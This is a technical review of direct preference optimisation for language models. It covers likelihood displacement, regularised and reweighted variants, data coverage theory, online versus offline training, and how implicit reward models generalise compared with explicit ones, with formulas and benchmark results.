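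Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and DPO raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the rates again. Most of the remaining pairs contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but filtering increased refusals more. Training on refusals and compliant answers from a wide range of other models, labelled by people, also caused no displacement.

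This is strong evidence that safety training can backfire when the two responses in a pair are alike, but weaker evidence for the filter as a general tool. The training set contained about 370 prompts, so the filtered version had fewer than 20 pairs. Razin and colleagues also used the largest learning rate at which training was stable, which probably made the falls larger. They did not test whether filtering improves ordinary instruction-following.

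### Restoring comparisons with unlabelled responses

Filtering changes the data and leaves the loss as it is. Guo and colleagues change the loss, starting from a way to split it into two parts. Take a pair with margin m, and let p be the share of annotators who prefer the first response. Since log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m, the average loss on the pair is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m) = −(p − ½)m + [−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)]

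The first part, which Guo and colleagues call the optimizer, falls as the margin widens in favour of the response most people chose. The part in brackets, the regularizer, is smallest when m = 0, so it pulls the two log-ratios together regardless of the labels. For C and A at the best margin, the two parts are −0.416 and 0.916, which add up to the loss of 0.500.

If the regularizer covered every pair of possible responses, it would keep the whole distribution close to the reference model's. It would reach its minimum only when all log-ratios were equal, and since both distributions sum to one, they would then be identical. A joint fall in the probabilities of C and A would increase the regularizer, because it would open gaps between their log-ratios and those of the other two responses. DPO, however, computes the regularizer only on labelled pairs, where a joint fall doesn't increase it.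 The regularizer doesn't use labels, so in principle it could include the unlabelled responses too, but their number makes this difficult.

Guo and colleagues propose proximalized preference optimisation (PRO), which treats all unlabelled responses to a prompt as a single "hyper response". The hyper response's probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so calculating it takes almost no extra computation. For preference pairs, one version of PRO amounts to DPO with invented labels, in which every labelled response ties with the hyper response.

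In the four-response example, the hyper response combines B and D. If the labelled pair and the hyper response have equal weight in the regularizer, the best policy raises the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.281 and gives A 0.305 and B and D together 0.414. With one labelled pair, the preferred response must become more likely at the optimum, because it has the highest ratio to its reference probability and those ratios average one. The optimum also stays finite when the labels are unanimous, provided that the regularizer is strong enough. But C is now slightly less likely than A instead of twice as likely, because the invented ties reduce the margin. Giving the labelled pair more weight brings the ratio of C to A closer to 2.

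PRO does not determine how the unlabelled responses' total probability is divided among them. In the example, D could receive all of the 0.414. Guo and colleagues argue that this is much less harmful than DPO's problem, because the total is fixed and nearly all unlabelled responses start out extremely improbable. With real responses, though, the hyper response has almost all the probability both before and after training, so fixing its total is a weak constraint, and PRO mainly keeps the labelled responses near their original probabilities.

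In experiments, this was enough to improve training. When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, DPO's responses grew sharply longer and won fewer comparisons during training, while PRO's length and win rate stayed steady. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, trying several values of beta for each method. The pairwise version of PRO had a length-corrected score of 20.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, against 18.4 for DPO. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, it scored 29.0 against DPO's 19.2. DPO was slightly ahead on ARC, a set of science questions, with 61.8 against 61.3. Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which uses numerical scores and sets a separate goal for each response, scored 17.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 26.4 on IFEval.

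### Penalties and other reward shapes

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, also blame the missing constraint on unseen responses, which they describe as a lack of normalisation in the implicit reward. The policy's own probabilities always sum to one, as they acknowledge, so what DPO lacks is information about how much of the total should go to responses outside the pair. Their remedy is to keep the pair's combined probability where it was, by adding a penalty to the loss:

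λ (log[(π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)) / (π_ref(y_w|x) + π_ref(y_l|x))])²

In practice they replace each probability with its geometric mean per token, which corrects for length as in SimPO. In the four-response example, C and A have a total probability of 0.6 under both the reference model and the target, so the penalty is zero at the target. For the policy that gives them a total of 0.03, the penalty is about 9λ. However, the penalty is not zero at the target for every pair. B and C have a total probability of 0.5 under the reference model and 0.7 under the target, so for that pair the penalty would pull the policy away from the target.

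The results were mixed. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalised version of DPO, which also averages log-probabilities over tokens, raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.7 to 25.0 per cent and turned an average loss of 3.3 points on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning into a gain of 3.0. Adding the penalty to SimPO lowered the same model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.7 to 25.5. With OLMo-7B, the penalty raised SimPO's score from 5.2 to 8.7 but increased the average loss on the other tests from 0.7 to 4.8 points.

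A simpler approach is to raise the probability of the preferred response directly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes two methods that do this. DPO-Positive penalises a fall in that probability, and the other method adds a fine-tuning term to DPO, as Meta did for Llama. Preventing the fall does not guarantee better answers, however. When Im and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO-Positive scored 15.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO with the fine-tuning term scored 4.1 per cent, compared with 21.7 per cent for plain DPO.

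AlphaPO changes the shape of the reward. Gupta and colleagues replace SimPO's average log-probability with

r(x,y) = β(1 − π(y|x)^(−α/|y|)) / α

which becomes SimPO's reward as α approaches zero. Other values of α change how strongly the loss pushes on each response, and therefore whether the preferred one rises. In their experiments displacement was largest near α = 0 and smaller for large positive or negative values, because the gradient then fades sooner on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. A small positive α gave the best answers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaPO scored 45.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, against SimPO's 42.1. On Gemma-2-9B its advantage was only 0.4 points. AlphaPO influences how far probabilities drift during training but sets no level for them. For positive α, a joint fall even widens the reward gap of a correctly ranked pair and so lowers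 the loss.

### When a fall is harmless

The harm from a fall in the preferred response's probability depends on which responses become more likely. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as "yes", so the answer stayed the same.

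The probability of a preferred response can fall even when training reaches its optimum. In the four-response example with β = ½, the target lowers the probability of B, which most people prefer to A, because C is better still. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) offers a similar explanation, as a hypothesis, for general instruction-following. Preferred responses often lie near the peaks of the reference distribution. If training teaches the model that many kinds of answer are acceptable, the model has to flatten those peaks, which lowers the probability of the preferred responses.

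A preferred response can also become less likely because of only a few words. Im and colleagues compared the probability of each token before and after DPO in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell furthest in each response typically dropped by about 10. A drop of that size makes the exact text about 22,000 times less likely, even if the model would still write nearly the same answer with one word changed. Im and colleagues use this to explain why DPO can improve a model's answers while making the preferred responses less likely.

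Razin and colleagues point out that almost any displacement is harmful in mathematics and other tasks with few correct answers, because most of the responses that could gain probability are wrong. They link this to earlier findings that DPO tends to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. Safety training is also at risk, even though a model can refuse in many acceptable ways, because when both responses in a pair are refusals, the probability they lose can go to compliance. The log-probability of the preferred responses looks much the same whether displacement is harmless or harmful, so trainers also have to sample from the model and check its responses.

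## Why a fixed dataset constrains generation only weakly

RLHF computes its KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. If the policy starts to produce text that the reference model would almost never write, that text appears in the next batch and the penalty rises. DPO trains on the same stored responses throughout. Other responses never enter the loss, even if the policy becomes more likely to produce them, so the policy can end up far from the reference model even though beta is meant to prevent this.

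### A pull that works near the reference model

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the problem to the shape of the loss. Let h again be the gap between the two log-ratios in a pair. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so h is zero, and close to that point

−log σ(βh) ≈ ln 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8

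The linear term falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The squared term grows as the log-ratios move apart in either direction, so it pulls them back together. When h is small, Guo and colleagues' regularizer is approximately this squared term, which plays the same role in DPO as the KL penalty does in RLHF.

How well it does this work depends on where the responses come from. Write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio of a response and g(y) for the gradient of its log-probability. For two responses sampled independently from the same distribution, the average gradient of h²/2 is

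E[(ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂))(g(y₁) − g(y₂))] = 2E[ℓ(y)g(y)] − 2E[ℓ(y)] · E[g(y)]

If that distribution is the current policy, the average of g is zero because the policy's probabilities sum to one. The second term then vanishes, and the first is twice the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref). So on responses sampled from the current policy, the squared term moves the policy in the same direction as the KL penalty.

If the responses are sampled from the reference model, those that are likely only under the policy contribute very little to the average. The second term also no longer vanishes. The average log-ratio is now −KL(π_ref ‖ π), so the term becomes 2KL(π_ref ‖ π) · E[g(y)]. Training moves against the gradient, so this term lowers the probability of the dataset's responses, both preferred and rejected, and its effect grows as the policy moves further from the reference model. This is another possible source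 of likelihood displacement. The first term partly offsets it by raising the probability of responses that have already become less likely.

In the four-response example, one policy that minimised the DPO loss on C and A raised the probability of D from 0.1 to 0.67. If the training pairs came from that policy, 89 per cent would include D, and the squared term would strongly constrain D's probability. Only 19 per cent of pairs from the reference model would include D, and a dataset that contains only C and A would have no such pairs.

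Nguyen and colleagues tested the argument on a problem with four actions. The reference model gives the actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and their rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. For values of β between 0.05 and 1, they fitted a policy to the target distribution and measured the cosine similarity between the gradient of the squared term and the gradient of the KL divergence. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It was high for large β, but fell quickly as β became small and could turn negative.

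In the exact target at β = 1, the best action has a probability of only 0.18, and the similarity is 0.91 for a policy with one adjustable score per action. At β = 0.05, the best action has a probability of 0.9998. The KL penalty would move probability from this action to the second-best one, whereas the squared term, averaged over the reference model's actions, lowers the scores of both and raises those of the two actions with zero reward, so the similarity falls to −0.05.

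### Reweighting old responses

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. Each sample counts in proportion to the ratio of its two probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues apply this to DPO by multiplying the loss on each pair by

w = [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] × [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

If both models can produce the same texts, the weighted average over the reference model's responses equals online DPO's average over the policy's own responses. In the four-action problem, the weighted squared term stayed closely aligned with the KL gradient for every β. The weights add almost no computation, because DPO already calculates all four probabilities.

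The difficulty is high variance, because a response's ratio is a product over its tokens and small changes multiply. For a pair of 100-token responses, the weight is about 17,000 if every token becomes 5 per cent more likely and about 0.00004 if every token becomes 5 per cent less likely. A handful of pairs can then dominate an update and make the gradient explode. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weight, which reduces the variance but biases the estimate. The best cap they tried was about 2.7 (a logarithm of 1).

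The low cap limits a pair's weight to 2.7 times its weight in ordinary DPO, but the weight can also fall almost to zero. Most of the benefit probably comes from lowering weights this far. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio fell during training, so fewer and fewer pairs contributed, and they compare the effect to early stopping. For example, under the policy that gave D a probability of 0.67, the pair "C over A" has a weight of 0.0025. Training on that pair has practically stopped, which prevents further drift, but reweighting cannot add D to the data.

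Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts. A separately trained reward model provided both the labels and the evaluation. At β = 0.01, most methods reached their best win rate after 30 to 40 per cent of the data and then declined. The weighted version kept improving or stayed level over two epochs, and its KL divergence settled at about 30. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's responses to those in the dataset 74.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.1 per cent for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the weighted version scored 6.3 and DPO scored 5.8. These gains are small, and the experiments did not include larger models. The method's stability at low β is better evidence for it.

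### What the data would have to cover

A weight can correct for how often a response appears in the data only if the response can appear there. *Understanding Preference Fine-Tuning Through the Lens of Coverage* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) studies this requirement, assuming that the dataset's responses come from the reference model. The dataset covers a policy if the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) never exceeds some constant C. Global coverage requires this for every policy that training could select, while local coverage requires it only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

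Song and colleagues prove that offline contrastive methods such as DPO need global coverage to guarantee convergence to the optimal policy, whereas online RLHF needs only local coverage. They differ because an offline loss cannot rule out a policy that favours a response missing from the data, such as D in the four-response example. RLHF learns its reward model from the same labels, and this model may also be wrong about the missing response. But the KL penalty on the policy's own output discourages the policy from producing that response, so the reward model has to be accurate only near the reference model.

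Global coverage is unattainable in practice for language. There are more than 10⁵¹⁰ texts of 100 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, so the reference model must give at least one of them a probability below 10⁻⁵¹⁰. To cover a policy that always writes this text, C would have to exceed 10⁵¹⁰. Local coverage always holds for some finite C, but Song and colleagues point out that C can still be large, which weakens the guarantee. They also prove that when coverage is partial, an offline method can return a policy whose KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, even though the method's loss is derived from an objective that penalises this divergence.

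Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) addresses the weak constraint of a fixed dataset by adding a KL penalty, estimated from the policy's own samples, to the DPO loss on the stored pairs. This requires generating text during training, but no new labels or reward model, because the KL divergence depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the text. On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO scored higher than DPO with GPT-4 as the judge and stayed closer to the reference model.

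Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, is a theoretically motivated offline method for addressing this weakness. It adds a chi-squared divergence penalty to the KL penalty. Let u be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The KL divergence is the average of log u over the policy's responses, while the chi-squared divergence is the average of u minus one. Coverage conditions limit u, so the new penalty discourages the policy from generating kinds of responses that have few examples in the dataset.

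If the whole penalty is β(KL + χ²/2), the optimal policy satisfies

r(x,y) = β(u + log u) + a constant for each prompt

where the KL penalty alone gives β log u. Suppose that one response keeps its reference probability and another has a reward 10β higher. Under the KL penalty, the better response becomes about 22,000 times more likely than under the reference model. With both penalties it becomes 8.8 times more likely. The probability of a response whose reward the data overstate can therefore grow far less. But a loss on a single pair still fixes only one difference, as in DPO.

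In Nguyen and colleagues' summarisation experiment, χPO was the only earlier method that did not deteriorate at β = 0.01. It also had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score of the methods they tested, 6.9 per cent, but its win rate on the Anthropic dialogues was 67.2 per cent, below DPO's 71.1 per cent.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Researchers saw the practical consequences before most of this theory appeared. In RLHF, over-optimisation means that a policy keeps gaining reward from an imperfect reward model while the true quality of its responses stagnates or falls. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found much the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of beta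 and three losses: DPO's, IPO's and that of SLiC, which stops widening the margin once it reaches a fixed size. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

fitted the win rates well, where a and b are constants estimated from the data. It peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues had earlier found that this formula describes RLHF. The fit is not strong evidence of a shared law, because a simple quadratic in d did about as well.

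When beta was low, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then declined. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once and drifted furthest, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Penalizing response length didn't remove the problem, so the models were not merely learning to write longer summaries.

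Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses missing from the data. They trained a small network on a toy task with three choices at each step and a single preference pair. Under all three losses, both sequences in the pair lost probability, while sequences outside it gained a substantial amount. For the summarisation models, this explanation is an inference from the toy task and the mathematics of the loss.

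### Better classifiers, worse generators

If missing responses were the whole explanation, a more varied dataset should help. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained 770-million-parameter policies online and offline with IPO's loss, so that the two kinds of training differed only in where the responses came from. An 11-billion-parameter model, used in place of human judges, labelled the initial dataset. The offline policies trained on this dataset, and a smaller preference model learned from the same labels to judge the online policies' responses.

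On four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, online training generally gave better responses than offline training at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak quality. Offline training had one advantage in the comparison, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of beta and training lengths for it but only one configuration for online training.

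Every response pair from an online run was then saved with its label, and a new policy was trained offline on this collection. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. Shuffling them keeps the same coverage, but each pair no longer matches the policy at that moment in training. On three of the four datasets, training on the shuffled collection was hardly better than training on the original offline data; on the chat dataset, it came close to online training. Mild shuffling did little harm. Training on responses from the final online policies, which were much better than those in the original dataset, also failed to close the gap with online training.

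The experiment doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, because the saved responses still fall far short of global coverage. But it shows that widening coverage as far as training realistically can is not enough. The result fits better with the analysis of the squared term, in which a pair constrains the policy properly only if it comes from the current policy.

Tang and colleagues also used the policies as classifiers, treating the response with the higher log-ratio as the preferred one. The offline policies classified 60 to 70 per cent of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online policies stayed at or below 50 per cent but wrote better responses. Even among the offline policies, accuracy was barely correlated with output quality. An offline policy trains on a fixed set of pairs and learns to distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one in each. An online policy's pairs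 change as it improves, so it never learns to classify any one set well, but each update acts on responses it is currently likely to give.

### Online and semi-online training in 2025

The 2024 experiments used models that were small even at the time. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues ran a comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, varying how often training updated the copy of the model that generates responses. In offline DPO, the starting model generated all the responses. Online DPO updated the generating copy after every training step, and semi-online DPO updated it every 5, 10 or 100 steps. An answer checker labelled solutions to mathematics problems, and an explicit reward model scored replies to ordinary user requests. They trained separate models for the two tasks.

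| Training method | Steps between updates | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | never updated | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

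Offline DPO beat the starting model on every benchmark, but training on fresh responses added about 5 more points in mathematics and 19 to 30 more in instruction-following. GPT-4 Turbo judged the instruction-following answers in the table. With GPT-4o as the judge, scores were lower but offline DPO was still well behind, at 38.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 against 60.1 per cent for online DPO. Math500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

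Online DPO and GRPO use very different losses, but their final results were much closer to each other than to those of offline DPO, so the source of the responses mattered more than the loss. Semi-online training did about as well as fully online training, in line with Tang and colleagues' finding that mild shuffling is harmless. It is also more efficient, because the model can generate all the responses for the next few steps in parallel. But in instruction-following, Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 steps too unstable to use.

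A policy can produce better responses without moving closer to the target distribution. In some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model along with the generating copy, so the policy was no longer held to its starting point. In mathematics, the online and semi-online models' next-token choices became much less random, and a bonus for randomness did not reliably prevent this. In instruction-following, responses grew longer as the models exploited the reward model's bias toward longer responses. All the results come from a single starting model.

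### The first tokens of a response

A policy can also rank two stored responses correctly and still begin its own response badly. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use the term "reward-generation gap" for the mismatch between the training objective and how a model generates text. A poor choice in the opening words affects everything the model writes after them, and the model is least certain about these early tokens. But DPO's implicit reward is an unweighted sum over tokens, so a few early tokens contribute little compared with hundreds of later ones. The preferred response can therefore have a much higher implicit reward than the rejected one even if their openings score about the same.

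Prefix-oriented equal-length training (POET) cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and leaves the loss unchanged. Because the cut falls at a different point in each pair, minimizing the loss requires separating preferred from rejected text at many lengths, which gives the openings of responses more influence.

Xiao and colleagues prove that comparing prefixes of equal length gives the same optimal policy as comparing full responses, if each prefix's score includes the value of the best continuation from that point. Nobody knows this value in practice. POET leaves it out and reuses the label of the full pair, assuming that truncation seldom changes which response is better. To check this, Xiao and colleagues had a model complete the truncated responses and a reward model compare each result with the shorter response in its pair. The ranking stayed the same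 in 91.4 to 98.5 per cent of cases, most often when the model completing the text had also written the original responses.

POET helped most when the training data came from other models. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it raised DPO's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.9 to 24.7 per cent, the largest gain that Xiao and colleagues report, and its Arena-Hard score from 11.2 to 14.6. With Llama-3-8B, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 16.9 to 28.4 and the Arena-Hard score from 18.6 to 25.5. POET also raised SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score, by 4.2 points with Mistral and 5.8 with Llama.

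The results were less clear for models that already followed instructions and trained on their own responses. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, POET raised DPO's length-corrected score from 65.9 to 70.4 but lowered the uncorrected score from 63.3 to 58.2 and the Arena-Hard score from 36.3 to 29.1. The responses were about a fifth shorter, and judges tend to favour longer answers when nothing corrects for length. With Gemma-2-9B, POET raised DPO's score by 1.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.5 on Arena-Hard.

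Part of POET's benefit may come from making both responses in a pair the same length, which keeps DPO from learning from the pair that longer answers are better. This can't be the whole explanation, since SimPO's responses became longer with POET for both base models and still improved. To test the openings directly, Xiao and colleagues took the first part of responses from models trained with and without POET, had the same fine-tuned model complete them, and scored the results with a reward model. The openings from the POET models led to better completions at every length they tried.

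## Why implicit rewards often generalise worse than explicit ones

A policy trained with DPO defines an implicit reward, beta times the log-ratio, that can score any response to any prompt. Trainers who run DPO for several rounds can use these scores to label new responses without paying for more human judgements. On new data, however, the implicit reward often picks the better response less reliably than an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs.

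### Two ways to compute a reward

The two kinds of reward can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. They differ only in how they turn the model's internal state into a number. An explicit reward model computes

r(x,y) = u · h(x,y)

where h(x,y) is the hidden vector after the model has read the prompt and the entire response, and u is a learned vector of weights. The implicit reward is a sum over the tokens of the response:

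r̂(x,y) = β Σₜ log[π(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

The policy computes each token's term in the implicit reward from the hidden vector that precedes the token, because at that point it is predicting the token. The token itself affects the term only through its output vector. An explicit reward model processes every token before it gives a score.

Researchers usually measure a reward by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

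### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two rewards using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained on one of three datasets at a time: UltraFeedback, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, or conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then tested each reward on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets.

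On pairs from the training dataset, the implicit reward was right 76.7 per cent of the time and the explicit model 76.6 per cent, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. On the other datasets, the averages fell to 63.5 per cent for the implicit reward and 66.3 per cent for the explicit model, and the explicit model was more accurate in over 90 per cent of the experiments.

These other datasets differed from the training data in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues ran two more experiments with Gemma-2B to separate the two changes. In one, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback but had Llama 3 models write new responses, which GPT-4 labelled. In the other, they trained the rewards on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one in both. Across all five settings, its accuracy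 was 3 per cent lower on average and 7 per cent lower at worst.

The gap is small enough that implicit rewards sometimes do better. When Gemma-2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward scored about a point higher than the explicit one on two of the five other datasets. It also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, averaging 60.1 per cent against 56.3. After training on either of the other two training datasets, the explicit model led on RewardBench by about 6 or 7 points.

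A difference of a few points in a reward's accuracy can still affect the policy trained with it. Lin and colleagues tested this by running further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B. In each round the policy wrote eight responses to every prompt, a reward scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a new preference pair. The starting model had a length-corrected score of 5.88 per cent on AlpacaEval, and DPO on UltraFeedback raised it to 10.09. Two further rounds raised it to 13.86 with the explicit reward model's labels and to 11.13 with the implicit reward's labels. Nearly all of this difference appeared in the first round. The test covers only one small model, but it shows that the implicit reward's less accurate labels led to worse responses.

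More recent models show a gap in the same direction. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of Tulu-3-8B-DPO averaged 55.4 per cent. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit reward model from the same Llama family, averaged 64.7 per cent, and a newer explicit model reached 70.0. These models were trained on different data, so the type of reward may account for only part of the difference.

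### Why the implicit reward depends on particular tokens

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trace the gap to how each reward changes during training. Using a method similar to that in Razin's work on likelihood displacement, they take one small training step on a preference pair and calculate how it changes the reward of another response. To simplify the formulas, they hold the hidden vectors fixed, so training adjusts only the weights u in the explicit model and the tokens' output vectors in the policy.

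In an explicit model, the reward of another response y changes in proportion to

h(x,y) · (h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l))

The explicit reward of a response y rises if its hidden vector is more closely aligned with the preferred response's than with the rejected one's. Because hidden vectors are known to encode meaning, a paraphrase of the preferred response should also gain reward, even if the two have no words in common.

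The formula for the implicit reward compares every position in the other response with every position in the training responses. Each comparison multiplies the inner product of the two hidden vectors by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. Let v be the token in the other response and w the token in the preferred response, and let p and q be the policy's next-token distributions at those two positions. The coefficient is

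ρ = 1[v = w] − q(v) − p(w) + Σ p(z)q(z), summed over every token z

where 1[v = w] equals one if the tokens are the same and zero otherwise. The rejected response contributes terms of the same form with the opposite sign.

The coefficient is positive when the two tokens match. When they differ it can be negative, and it is most negative when each token would have been likely in the other's place, as is typical of near-synonyms. Suppose both positions have the same distribution, with 0.5 for "yes", 0.4 for "certainly" and 0.1 for "no". If the preferred token is "yes", the coefficient is 0.42 for "yes" and −0.48 for "certainly". When the rejected token, "no", is also taken into account, one training step changes the log-probabilities of "yes", "certainly" and "no" in the proportions 0.60, −0.40 and −1.40. Training the policy to say "yes" therefore lowers the reward of "certainly", although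 the two mean the same here.

A theorem by Razin and colleagues describes an extreme case. It assumes that the hidden vectors stay fixed, every training response is a single token, both kinds of reward can fit the training pairs, and the training steps are small enough. Gradient descent then fits every training pair with either reward, but on pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50 per cent throughout.

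If the vocabulary in the example also contained "nope", a step on "yes" over "no" would change the log-probabilities of "certainly" and "nope" by the same amount, because the step would affect them only through the softmax function, which acts on all tokens alike. Both tokens start with an implicit reward of zero, since the policy initially equals the reference model, so they remain tied. The explicit model does better if its hidden vectors are well organised. Its weights converge to the direction that separates the training pairs by the widest margin, and it then correctly ranks every new pair that this direction separates correctly.

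Implicit rewards can still generalise in cases the theorem does not cover. Im and Li had already proved, under similar conditions, that an implicit reward can rank responses correctly on new prompts if the responses themselves were in the training data. Ordinary responses also reuse tokens from the training data, and ordinary training changes the hidden vectors. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the same weakness appears in practice.

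### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues first ran a simple test, training all the parameters of four models with about 1 to 1.5 billion each. The prompts asked whether a model agreed with a statement, and the models learned to prefer sentences such as "A truthful reply is yes" to sentences such as "My judgement: no". Implicit and explicit rewards both ranked these sentences perfectly, even on new prompts.

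The test then replaced the sentences with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2 per cent of the time. This is far below chance, so they were systematically ranking disagreement above agreement. This may be partly because the paraphrased agreements begin with "My", as half of the rejected training sentences did. This overlap would mislead only a reward that relies on particular tokens.

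The larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each learned from 2,000 pairs of chat responses from UltraFeedback or from 1,000 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems from the RewardMATH dataset. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. The accuracies below are averages over the six models.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
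|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
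| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The explicit models were more accurate than the implicit rewards on paraphrased and translated chat, but they were already 10.6 points ahead on the original wording. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by almost the same amount for both, 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit rewards. Translation lowered it by 9 to 11 points for the explicit models and only about 3 for the implicit rewards. Razin and colleagues argue that the original test set already changes the wording, because its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. That is plausible, but it makes the effect of wording hard to separate from any other advantage explicit models have on chat.

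The evidence from mathematics is clearer. After training on RewardMATH, explicit and implicit rewards were both about 97 per cent accurate on its held-out pairs. Razin and colleagues also tested them on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which they treat as a change of wording within the same subject. The explicit rewards reached 98.8 per cent accuracy there, while the implicit rewards fell to roughly chance. This result comes from one test set, but it holds for every model.

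When the subject changed between training and testing, the implicit rewards did as well as the explicit ones or better. After training on chat, the implicit models averaged 72.0 per cent on the three mathematics and code tests, compared with 62.1 for the explicit models. They also did better on code after training on mathematics. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation of this advantage to future work. Whether implicit rewards generalise worse therefore depends on the kind of change.

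Experiments also disagree about what happens when the subject changes. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward model scored 83.0 per cent on RewardBench's reasoning section, which covers mathematics and code, and the implicit reward scored 71.7. On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found no overall gap in accuracy, whereas Razin and colleagues found a large one for chat. The amount of training data may partly explain the disagreement, since Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and Razin and colleagues on 2,000.

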